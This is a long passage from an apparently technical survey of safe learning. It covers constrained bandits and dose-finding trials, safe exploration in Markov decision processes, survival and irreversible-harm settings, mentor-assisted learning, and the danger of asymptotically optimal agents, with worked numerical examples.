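An arm's contribution to the regret bound depends on the larger of its two gaps. Chen and colleagues tested this with three arms, a risk limit of 0.5 and 100 runs of 20,000 rounds. In the first experiment, the best safe arm had a reward and risk of 0.5. Another arm's reward and risk were both lower by g, and the third arm's were both higher by g, with g between 0.04 and 0.4. Median regret fell in inverse proportion to g, as the leading terms predict, from about 250 at g = 0.04 to 22 at g = 0.4.

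The second experiment kept the larger gaps but changed the other means, so that the low-reward arm also exceeded the limit by g/10. The results barely changed. The paper describes this as shrinking the smaller gaps tenfold. By its own definition, however, those gaps were zero in the first experiment, because the low-reward arm was safe and the unsafe arm had a high reward.

The second experiment was almost certain to come out as it did, because a safety gap of g/10 gives about one hundredth as much information per play as a reward gap of g. Even a strategy that combined both kinds of evidence would need only about 1% fewer plays. An arm with equal reward and safety gaps would have been a better test, because combining the evidence could then halve the number of plays.

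### The case for each measure

Counting unsafe plays makes sense if the limit is a promise to each patient. An ethics board might approve a trial on condition that nobody gets a dose with an infection risk above 21%. Everyone who gets such a dose then has the same complaint, whatever the size of the excess. Counting also avoids weighing infections against benefits. But the count can depend on differences too small to detect in practice. A learner would need more than three million plays to establish that a risk of 0.209 exceeds 0.208.

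The total excess is the expected number of infections beyond those expected at the permitted risk. Giving 300 mg to 570 patients adds 0.083 × 570, or about 47, infections. Chen and colleagues prefer a measure of this kind because small violations matter little. The total is the same for 1,000 patients with an excess of 0.01 each as for 100 patients with an excess of 0.1 each. Treating these cases as equivalent is reasonable for mild infections but harder to accept when a few people bear severe harm.

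Safe-bandit regret is higher for a play of the placebo (0.109) than for a play of 300 mg (0.083), just as it was higher for C than for B in the earlier example. Someone who disagrees with this ranking can multiply Γ by ten when calculating regret. The learner would still make the same choices, because the algorithm uses only the limit and the readings, not the gaps. The measure matters when people choose between algorithms or decide how cautious to make the safety index.

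A limit on average risk over the whole run is the most permissive. The infection risk at 75 mg is 0.026 below the limit, so a learner restricted only on average could give 300 mg to 24% of patients, about 11,900 people. Compared with giving everyone 75 mg, this would produce about 810 more responses and 1,300 more infections. A limit on the average suits a hospital that has to keep total infections within its capacity to treat them, but it gives little protection to the patients on 300 mg.

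### The harm of a single play

All of these measures use an arm's mean risk, whereas Dragazis and Pacchiano, as mentioned earlier, limit the harm that actually occurs. In their model, a dose a causes harm of

g(a) · (c + noise),

where c depends linearly on the patient's features and g is a known curve that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose. The learner permits a dose only if

g(a) · (highest plausible c + κ·√(2·log(1/δ))) ≤ limit.

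As long as c is within its confidence range, each patient's harm then exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation κ, and the learner must know κ.

The rule is cautious because it has to work for every such distribution. In the earlier toxicity-score example, where δ is 1%, it permits only half the full dose. If the learner knew that the noise was normal, it could permit 58%. The guarantee applies to one patient at a time. Keeping all 50,000 patients in a trial below the limit with probability 95% would require a δ of one in a million, and the permitted dose would fall to 34%.

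In simulations of 10,000 rounds, harm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of plays under this rule, compared with 13% to 24% under a rule that limited only the mean. Dragazis and Pacchiano also tried their method on battery-charging data and left clinical tests to future work.

The approach adds little when harm is a yes/no event such as an infection, because keeping its probability below δ is the same as limiting the mean risk to δ. In the arthritis trial, any δ below 0.16 would rule out even the placebo. The infection rate on placebo also conflicts with the model's assumption that a zero dose causes no harm.

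### Aiming at the limit instead of staying below it

Early cancer trials often look for the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target θ, usually between 0.2 and 0.35, on the reasoning that more toxic doses also tend to work better. Under this aim, toxicity slightly above the target is no worse than toxicity slightly below it. For the arthritis figures, a trial with a target of 0.20 would choose 150 mg, whose toxicity is 0.009 above the target, over 75 mg, whose toxicity is 0.016 below it.

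*On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) explains why optimism doesn't carry over to this problem. An optimistic learner would score each dose by its smallest plausible distance from the target. Early in a trial, the plausible ranges of several doses may all contain the target, so those doses would tie at zero.

They use Thompson sampling instead. The learner draws a toxicity for each dose from its Beta posterior and gives the dose whose draw is closest to θ. Unlike in the safe-bandit problem, a dose exactly on the target causes no difficulty, because the learner compares the doses with each other and not with a fixed limit.

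Aziz and colleagues prove that, in a trial with n patients, a wrong dose with toxicity p gets at most about log n / d(p‖p′) plays in the long run. Here p′ is either the toxicity of the best dose or its mirror image on the other side of the target, whichever is closer to p. If the target is 0.30 and the best dose has toxicity 0.28, the algorithm has to distinguish a dose with toxicity 0.40 from one with toxicity 0.32. A lower bound matches this result unless the best dose is exactly on the target.

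These bounds mean little for trials of realistic size, so Aziz and colleagues also simulated trials with six doses, 36 patients and a target of 0.30. In one scenario, the toxicities were 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.53, and they repeated the trial 2,000 times:

| Design | Recommends the right dose | Patients given a dose above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, doses treated as unrelated | 23% | 45% |
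| Continual reassessment method | 42% | 32% |
| Thompson sampling with a dose-toxicity curve and restricted doses | 42% | 16% |

The second design fits a curve that rises with dose and gives the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. The third uses the same kind of curve, never skips an untested dose and avoids doses that are probably too toxic. In this scenario, it halves the number of overdosed patients and recommends the right dose at least as often. With only 36 patients, knowing that toxicity rises with dose helps far more than a logarithmic guarantee.

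Chen and colleagues object that such designs don't suit a comparison of several drugs, which have no natural order. Even in the arthritis trial, infections were more common at 25 mg than at 75 mg, although chance could explain that. Aziz and colleagues also study a case where efficacy stops rising beyond some dose, which is closer to the safe-bandit problem. The aim is then to find, among the doses with toxicity of at most θ, the smallest one that achieves the highest efficacy, so exceeding the limit is now worse than falling short of it.

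### Finding the best safe arm and stopping

A trial can also aim only at a correct final choice. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, study a learner that chooses an arm in each step and tests either its performance or one of its risks. It stops once it can name the best safe arm with an error probability of at most δ. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, they prove that this takes at least

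2·H·log(1/(2.4δ)) tests on average.

H is the sum of every arm's difficulty. A wrong arm contributes 1/gap² for whichever of its failings is easier to prove. The best safe arm contributes 1/margin² for each limit, where the margin is its distance below that limit. If there are other safe arms, the best one also contributes a term for beating the next-best.

Cai and Kandasamy use the same arthritis data with two limits, 0.5 on the rate of adverse events of any kind and 0.25 on the rate of infections. Only the 150 mg dose meets both. The 75 mg dose, which is best when the only limit is 0.21 on infections, has an adverse event rate of 0.61. The placebo's rate is 0.58, so it can't serve here as the harmless fallback that Chen and colleagues suggest adding.

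On these figures, H is about 1,730, and about 1,410 of that comes from proving that 150 mg meets both limits. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 4,900 tests, or 1,200 if the standard deviation is 0.5, a more realistic value for yes/no outcomes. A doubly optimistic learner avoids most of these tests because it never has to prove that its preferred arm is safe. If the best safe arm lay exactly on a limit, the proof would need infinitely many tests, so Cai and Kandasamy assume that no risk equals its limit.

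Their method minimises the number of tests and does not penalise harm during the search. That fits laboratory work, where scientists measure a compound's potency and toxicity in separate experiments. For tests on patients, *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) requires the learner to satisfy unknown safety limits while it searches. Each arm is a drug with an adjustable dose, so the learner can start with a low dose.

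Other work fixes the number of plays in advance and minimises the probability of a wrong final choice. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) makes this probability fall at the best possible exponential rate for linear problems, and *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) treats grouped arms. Such rates require many plays of inferior arms. Kagrecha and colleagues showed, for the question of whether any safe arm exists, that if a learner keeps regret low, its error probability falls much more slowly.

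### Recent trial designs

*Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for choosing doses that combines two Thompson samplers, one for efficacy and one for safety. The learner gives efficacy a weight w and safety a weight 1 − w, with no risk limit. The earlier objection to fixed weights matters little for the arthritis figures, where any w between about 0.18 and 0.62 ranks 75 mg first. But a hospital that accepted infection risks of up to 0.30 would want 300 mg, and would have to find a weight above 0.62 to get it. Kanrar and colleagues tested the design in simulations and on existing data from a hair loss trial.

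*Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents* (2026) simulates trials of two drugs given together. It separately reports the percentage of 36 participants who get a combination with mean toxicity above the limit and how often the final choice is above the limit. The design uses a fallback when no permitted combination meets the assignment criterion, but stops the trial if this happens three times in a row. Con-LCB would instead continue with the least risky arm.

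None of these studies used doubly optimistic indices in a live trial, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation. Doctors would have to judge a live trial by the adverse events they observe, because the number of unsafe plays and the total excess both depend on the true mean risks, which are known only in a simulation.

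## Learning agents whose actions change their later options

Safe bandit strategies apply the more general principle that a learner should be safe while it learns, not only afterward. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) states this principle for reinforcement learning, where a learner improves by acting and observing the results. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation, and the paper requires every policy the learner uses during training to be safe, as well as the final one. A learner that trains in a perfect simulator doesn't need this protection, because crashes there don't hurt anyone.

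Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed safe exploration among several practical research problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. They note that a bad experiment in a video game loses some points, but a robot can destroy itself or enter a state it can't get out of. They say that common exploration methods, such as choosing actions at random or being optimistic about unexplored ones, ignore these dangers. They also think a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. For example, it is enough to tell someone who wants to learn about tigers that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

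Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules cover only the failures the engineers thought of. Amodei and colleagues list alternatives, including permitting an action only if a trusted policy could recover from it. The helicopter may then dive as long as it can still pull out in time.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising harm arising from a learning process, but argues that the algorithm is often not the main problem. It discusses self-driving vehicle accidents that US investigators blamed mainly on missing safety measures around the technology, and in one case on the company's "inadequate safety culture".

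### What a bandit leaves out

In a Markov decision process, an action can change the learner's later options, whereas in a bandit, giving treatment B to one patient doesn't change the options for the next. The learner is always in one of several states. Each action yields a reward and a harm reading, then moves the learner to another state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

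*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes SafeOpt as essentially a bandit algorithm, because it can test any setting it has certified as safe, whatever it tested before. A rover can't jump between places in this way, so a safe place is useful to it only if it can get there and leave again by a safe path.

Suppose a rover starts each episode on a plain and makes two drives, each with a risk limit of 0.5. The short cut gives slightly more reward than the long way round.

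| State | Action | Risk | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Long way round | 0.2 | Ridge |
| Plain | Short cut | 0.2 | Ridge (80%) or crater (20%) |
| Ridge | Either action | 0.2 | End of episode |
| Crater | Either action | 0.7 | End of episode |

Both actions on the plain are well within the limit, so a learner that used only these two actions' harm readings would prefer the short cut. But one time in five, the short cut leads to a place where every action breaks the limit.

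### Working backwards from the end

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines safety backwards from the last step. After that step, every state counts as safe. Before then, a state is safe if it offers at least one safe action, and an action is safe if its own risk is within the limit and every state it can lead to is safe.

In the example, the ridge is safe and the crater isn't. On the plain, the long way round is safe because it leads only to the ridge. The short cut is unsafe because it can lead to the crater, even though the drive itself is harmless. In a longer episode, the same calculation continues back to the first step, so a dead end can rule out actions many steps earlier.

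Under this definition, an action that causes ordinary harm half the time can be safe, but even a 0.1% chance of reaching a dead end such as the crater makes an action unsafe. This makes sense if the crater destroys the rover. If reaching the crater only means one risky drive, the short cut adds an expected excess of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per episode, and excluding it seems too strict.

### Double optimism over several steps

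Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE), the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, applies the backward definition to favourable estimates. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It computes a lower bound L on the risk of every action in every state.
2. Starting from the last step, it permits an action if L is within the limit and every next state it has observed after that action still has a permitted action.
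3. It plans the episode with the highest plausible total reward, using only permitted actions.

It then carries out the plan and records the rewards, the harm readings and the states it reached.

The learner is optimistic about where actions lead as well as about their risk. Until the short cut first ends in the crater, the learner plans as if that could not happen. After that, it keeps taking the short cut until it has enough harm readings to rule out both actions in the crater. The next backward calculation removes the short cut. With high probability, the learner never excludes a truly safe action. It doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist from the starting state.

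If the learner reaches a state with no permitted action, it chooses the action with the highest plausible reward. Con-LCB instead chooses the least risky arm, which seems better for a rover already in danger.

A simulation by Zuo and colleagues shows how much the backward step matters. One of two branches gave a higher reward but led, three steps later, to a state where both actions exceeded the limit. Over 10,000 episodes, SVAE's total violation averaged 12. A version that used only each action's own harm readings reached 1,994. It correctly ruled out both actions in the unsafe state but kept entering the branch in nearly every episode.

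### How long it takes to rule out a rare dead end

An action that exceeds the limit by 0.2 takes a number of readings proportional to 1/0.2² = 25 to rule out. The crater has two such actions, and only one short cut in five produces a reading. The number of short cuts needed is therefore proportional to

(25 + 25) / 0.2 = 250.

Zuo and colleagues add up such terms over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach, and call the total the safety identification complexity. They also prove a lower bound. It implies that any rule needs at least 250/32 × log 10, or about 18, short cuts on average if it drops the short cut with probability at least 95% when the short cut is unsafe, and at most 5% when one of the crater's actions is safe.

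They simulated a problem almost identical to the rover's, with a limit of 0.6 and the same excess of 0.2. When the chance of reaching the dead end fell from 40% to 5%, the average number of times the learner took the unsafe first action rose from 117 to 932. But the learner visited the dead end 46.5 times on average in every case, so its total violation stayed at 9.3. Rare dead ends therefore look much worse if one counts unsafe actions than if one adds up the excess.

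Zuo and colleagues rescaled the confidence bounds by tuned factors, so the bounds in these runs are narrower than those in the theorems. With the original width, the learner would need about 990 readings of each action in the dead end. Because the chance of getting there is 20%, collecting them would take about 9,900 unsafe first actions, nearly the whole run, compared with 230 in the simulation.

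### What Zuo and colleagues prove about SVAE

If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed gap, SVAE's total violation is polylogarithmic: it grows only like a power of log K, where K is the number of episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the bound is of order

S·A·H / gap + S²·A·H²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The second term allows for surprises. Each of the S²·A·H possible moves can take the learner by surprise only once, and the rest of that episode has at most H steps. Without a fixed gap, violation can grow like √K.

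The bound on SVAE's regret against the best safe policy has two main parts. One comes from ruling out unsafe actions and stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors, once K exceeds the identification complexity. The other depends on how much the total reward varies by chance. It is zero if every safe policy earns a fixed amount, but otherwise it can grow like √K even on a fixed problem. Treatments A, B and C form a one-step problem with random outcomes, so for them this guarantee is weaker than the logarithmic one of Chen and colleagues.

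A lower bound shows that both parts are necessary. For every algorithm, there are problems on which regret grows with the variance of the rewards and with the identification complexity. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about H·√S for the identification complexity.

Zuo and colleagues also tested SVAE on a 5 × 5 grid with 20 moves per episode, where the direct route to the goal crosses a line of moves with risks of 0.70 to 0.85, above the limit of 0.6. Over 10,000 episodes, total violation averaged 1,426 for SVAE, 1,546 for an earlier method with the same backward rule, and 2,816 for a learner that ignored safety. In the last 500 episodes, SVAE still exceeded the limit by 0.047 per episode, which amounts to one unsafe move every two to five episodes. Its average reward in those episodes was slightly above that of the best safe policy, and its regret over the whole run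 was negative. Unlike safe-bandit regret, this measure lets extra reward from unsafe moves cancel losses elsewhere.

### Keeping a way back

A cautious learner takes a step only if it can already show that it can return afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration methods assume the learner can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the learner, it can get home with at least a chosen probability.

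They require a single return policy that works, with the chosen probability, across all the worlds the learner considers possible. A learner can be certain that a way back exists without having such a policy. In one of their examples, it knows that one of two routes leads home but not which one. Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so their algorithm imposes a stricter condition that standard methods can check.

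In simulations on a map of Mars, a rover with no required chance of return soon got stuck in a crater. It reduced uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy in 15,000 steps. Requiring a 98% chance of return raised this to 7,680, and requiring only 70% raised it to 35,975. Some caution helped exploration here because a stuck rover learns nothing more, but the 98% requirement eliminated most of this benefit.

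Being able to return doesn't prevent harm along the way, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a safety limit. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if the state satisfies the limit even on a cautious estimate, is one step from the states it already trusts, and has a route back to them through safe states. In the paper's Mars simulation, a version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit tried to drive on a slope that was too steep.

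Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP needs a safe starting point and a risk that changes smoothly from place to place. Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the safe zone can grow only if data from inside it also give information about what lies outside. Unrelated arms present the same difficulty, since data from one arm give no information about the others. The method Yang and colleagues propose had no safety violations in simulated control tasks.

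In CoLSafe-MDP, Murali and colleagues replace SafeMDP's statistical model with a local average that takes much less computation to update. On Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP had no violations, while the earlier SNO-MDP had one. They also report that it certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. The figure of 1,979 can't be right, because the map they describe is a 40 × 40 grid with 1,600 cells.

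### Limits on the harm of a whole episode

Many methods limit the expected total harm of an episode instead of the risk of each action. For the rover, a limit of 0.5 per drive would become a budget of 1 for two drives. The short cut has an expected total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5, which is well within the budget. Such a limit treats dead ends like any other harm, so it would allow even driving straight into the crater every time, which has an expected total of 0.9.

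Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) use such a limit in *DOPE* and aim never to exceed it. The name stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". The method is optimistic about the reward and about how actions change the state, but pessimistic about harm, so it adds a penalty to the estimated harm of actions that the learner has rarely tried.

The penalty keeps the learner safe but discourages exploration. When Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier optimistic-pessimistic method, it relied on its safe baseline policy for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly for a long time. DOPE counteracts this with extra optimism, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods in their simulations.

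DOPE needs a baseline policy whose expected harm is known and below the limit. With high probability, DOPE never exceeds the limit. Its regret bound over K episodes is of order √K divided by the gap between the limit and the baseline's expected harm. In the doubly optimistic methods that Efroni and colleagues published in 2020, both regret and violation of the limit can reach order √K.

DOPE keeps separate estimates for every state and action, which is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER for such problems. SOOPER starts from a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or existing data, and keeps it as a fallback. Before each action, the learner adds the harm so far in the episode to the worst plausible harm from taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the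 total reaches the budget, the learner hands control to the cautious policy immediately. With a budget of 10 and harm of 6 so far, it would take the action if the worst plausible further harm were 3 but hand over if it were 4.5.

The learner plans in a simulation that ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. It then receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn, which gives it an incentive to find behaviour that earns more without triggering the handover. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to explore.

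*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different algorithm, SBSRL. The learner draws many possible models of how the world responds to its actions and uses a policy only if the expected harm stays below a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If it draws enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth, so the policy is probably safe in reality too. SBSRL also requires each episode to provide a minimum amount of information, and exploration ends when no safe policy can provide it.

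### Proofs and tests

The guarantees in the third column hold with high probability if the assumptions are right.

| Method | What the learner needs | What its designers proved | Tests | Measured violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAE | Finitely many states and actions, an unknown safe policy | Violation polylogarithmic for a fixed gap, otherwise of order √K | Grid navigation, small constructed problems | Still occurring on the grid after 10,000 episodes |
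| SafeMDP | Known, deterministic moves, smooth risk, a safe start | No unsafe step, full exploration of the safely reachable area | Mars terrain, 120 × 70 m | None, with over 80% of that area explored |
| CoLSafe-MDP | Known, deterministic moves, risk and reward of known steepness, a safe start | No unsafe step, a nearly optimal policy in finite time | Random 20 × 20 grid, Mars terrain | None |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy, smooth dynamics, a model with reliable error bounds | Expected harm within budget in every episode, regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Five simulated control tasks, control from camera images, a start from recorded data, a real model race car | Within budget throughout |
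| SBSRL | A policy that is safe by a margin, smooth dynamics, a known bound on the starting model's error | Expected harm within budget in every episode, a nearly optimal reachable policy in finite time | Simulated pendulum and cart-pole, a real model race car | Within budget throughout |

The good results in the last column mostly come from versions that the proofs don't cover. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence bounds than their theorem requires. For SOOPER's tests and SBSRL's race car, the researchers modeled the world with several neural networks and used the differences between them to represent uncertainty. Nobody has proved that these differences are large enough to cover the real errors.

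SBSRL's theorem also requires a huge number of sampled models. The race car's observations contain 45 numbers, and for a model with that many variables, a 5% failure probability would take at least 18 billion samples, even if the error bound B for the starting model were only 1. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Their comparison with a simpler learner, which checked the budget only against the average model, is more convincing than the absence of violations alone. The simpler learner exceeded the budget in both simulated tasks, so the tasks were hard enough to reveal unsafe behaviour.

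An agent can stay within its safety budget and still cause harm. Wendl and colleagues usually estimated expected harm by averaging over 128 runs, which can hide a few bad ones. In SBSRL's race-car test, harm was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle, so any budget above zero allows some collisions. On the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy across five repetitions, and SBSRL also improved on its starting policy across three repetitions.

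SVAE, DOPE, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn in episodes. The learner is reset to a starting state after each episode, so a rover that drove into the crater begins the next one back on the plain. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both describe learning without such resets as an open problem.

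## Harm that cannot be undone

Bandit strategies, like agents that learn in episodes, assume that a mistake does limited harm and that play continues afterward. For example, one play of treatment B adds 0.1 to regret, and the learner moves on to the next patient. Every logarithmic bound multiplies a small number of plays by a limited loss per play, so it does not help if one play can destroy everything that would have followed.

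Suppose that each play of B ends the process with probability q, for example because a death makes the authorities stop the trial. A doubly optimistic learner plays B about 537 times in 50,000 rounds, so the process survives with probability (1−q)^537:

| q | Chance of surviving 537 plays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

With q = 0.01, the run ends on average at the hundredth play of B. Since the learner plays B in most of the early rounds, it usually loses nearly the whole run, and expected regret grows in proportion to T. Survival becomes less likely as T grows, because the learner plays B about 49.7·log T times. At q = 0.01, the probability of survival is about 1/√T.

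The learner also cannot measure q, the probability that a play of B ends the process, in time. If B has not ended the process in 300 plays, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that q is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 plays in which B did not end the process. Ordinary harm readings help estimate q only if milder harms predict the fatal one.

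### Ruin from accumulated losses

In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a process that stops when the learner's losses use up a fixed reserve. In a drug trial, an ethics committee might set this reserve. They prove that no strategy can achieve sublinear regret on every problem, because every strategy falls behind some other strategy on some problem by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. Over a long run, a sensible strategy's expected reward is roughly its survival probability times what it would earn if ruin were impossible.

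The arm with the highest mean reward may then be the wrong one to start with. Suppose a steady arm wins 1 with probability 0.2, loses 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives 0, while a bold arm wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4. The bold arm earns 0.2 per round on average and the steady arm 0.1. But a learner that starts with a reserve of 5 and plays only the bold arm is ruined with probability (2/3)^5, or 13%. With only the steady arm, the probability is (1/2)^5, or 3%. A learner given these probabilities could play the steady arm until its reserve reached 20, say, and then switch. Its risk of ruin would stay near 3%, and it would earn almost 0.2 per round in the long run. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds an adjustable weight on avoiding ruin to the objective.

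A shrinking reserve at least gives the learner some warning. A single fatal play gives none.

### Why trial and error is not enough

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. A learner has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 per round and leaves the state unchanged, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the effects are swapped. The learner has no evidence about which world it is in before its first choice, so in at least one of them it enters the trap with probability at least one half. With a probability of one half, the average loss over 50,000 rounds is about 25,000. In an ordinary bandit with the same rewards, a wrong first choice would reduce the total reward by 1.

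No algorithm can avoid this problem if it learns only from its own trials. It needs outside information, which could come from a person who already knows how to act safely.

### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when a mentor's help is enough to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. In each round, the learner sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees which action the mentor takes in x. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner never observes μ, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

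The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run, so regret is

(product of μ over all rounds with the mentor's actions) − (the same product with the learner's actions).

The total risk over all T rounds, not just the average risk per round, has to approach zero as T grows. A risk of 1/√T per round vanishes as runs get longer, but the chance of surviving T such rounds is about exp(−√T), which is practically zero at T = 50,000. The learner must also become self-sufficient, meaning that the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T.

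Plaut and colleagues make an assumption they call local generalization, which lets the learner apply knowledge from one situation to another. If the learner in situation x takes the mentor's action for situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. If the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret tends to 1, so on some problems the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the learner in the next.

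With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and at most 1,000 questions, the learner never asks about at least 9,000 sections. It therefore has to guess in about 900,000 rounds, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, because the sections are narrow and L limits how fast risk can rise within them. But 450,000 such risks add up to about 11.25, so the chance of survival is roughly exp(−11.25), or about 1 in 80,000.

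The impossibility disappears if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. For two actions, they prove that regret tends to zero and questions grow more slowly than T under either of two conditions:

- The class has finite VC dimension, and the situations are "smooth", which means that no set of situations is more than a fixed factor likelier than under a uniform draw.
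- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. The situations may then arrive in any order, even one that an adversary chooses.

The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of yes/no answers. For rules of the form "treat if blood pressure is above c", it is 1, because no such rule treats one patient but not another with higher blood pressure. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For the same rules it is infinite, because the adversary can keep choosing patients closer to the unknown cut-off.

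These are standard conditions for learning without danger. In effect, the result shows that a policy class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless is also learnable when they may be fatal, provided the learner can ask for help. The impossibility proof does not meet these conditions because the number of sections it uses grows with T, which makes the VC dimension infinite.

### How unfamiliar is too unfamiliar

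The follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turns the method into a general recipe. It starts from any ordinary algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions, and adds a check. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It computes the action that the ordinary algorithm proposes.
2. Among earlier situations in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar, it looks for the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action.
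3. If the distance is at most a threshold ε, it takes the proposed action.
4. If the distance is larger, or there is no such case, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.

The comparison must be with a similar case in which the mentor took the same action. If the algorithm proposes surgery, a similar patient for whom the mentor chose tablets does not show that surgery is safe. If the mentor operated on a patient within distance ε, local generalization implies that operating on this patient adds at most L·ε to the risk, even if it is the wrong choice.

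The ordinary algorithm must also ask some questions at random times, because it learns only from answers. If it makes R mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most L·ε·R. The threshold controls how much risk each mistake can add, and the random questions reduce the number of mistakes.

A smaller threshold means more questions. The learner needs enough stored cases to have one near every situation it may meet, and that number grows like 1/εⁿ. Halving ε halves the risk bound, but with two measurements per patient it roughly quadruples the number of cases, and with ten it multiplies the number by 1,024. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds come to:

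| Measurements n | Threshold ε | Questions | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten measurements, the learner queries in more than half of all rounds, and the guarantee is still weak. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded cases could improve them considerably.

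The result also extends to problems where actions change the learner's later situation and nobody resets it. Regret there is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the learner's total, so a learner that falls into a crater the mentor would have avoided keeps losing reward until the end. If the total added risk of going astray is small, the learner's situation in any round is almost as good as the mentor's would have been. The lost reward is then at most about T times that risk. Since the risk shrinks as T grows, the loss grows more slowly than T, at the order given in the "Questions" column.

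In these results, the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's method can do better than its mentor if the mentor never enters a trap and takes the best action at least occasionally. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor. It takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the mentor might take that action too. For a planning horizon of H rounds, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of questions is of order H^(1/4), or about 3,300 and 15 at H = 50,000. But the proof covers only finitely many states and hypotheses, and with a hundred hypotheses, both figures are at least 1,000 times larger.

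### Optimal in every world, and destroyed in this one

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that strong asymptotic optimality, a common goal for learning agents, is itself dangerous. An agent has this property if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. The requirement seems modest because past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent in a trap counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

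Their theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which they call "No Heaven": no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every event E, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

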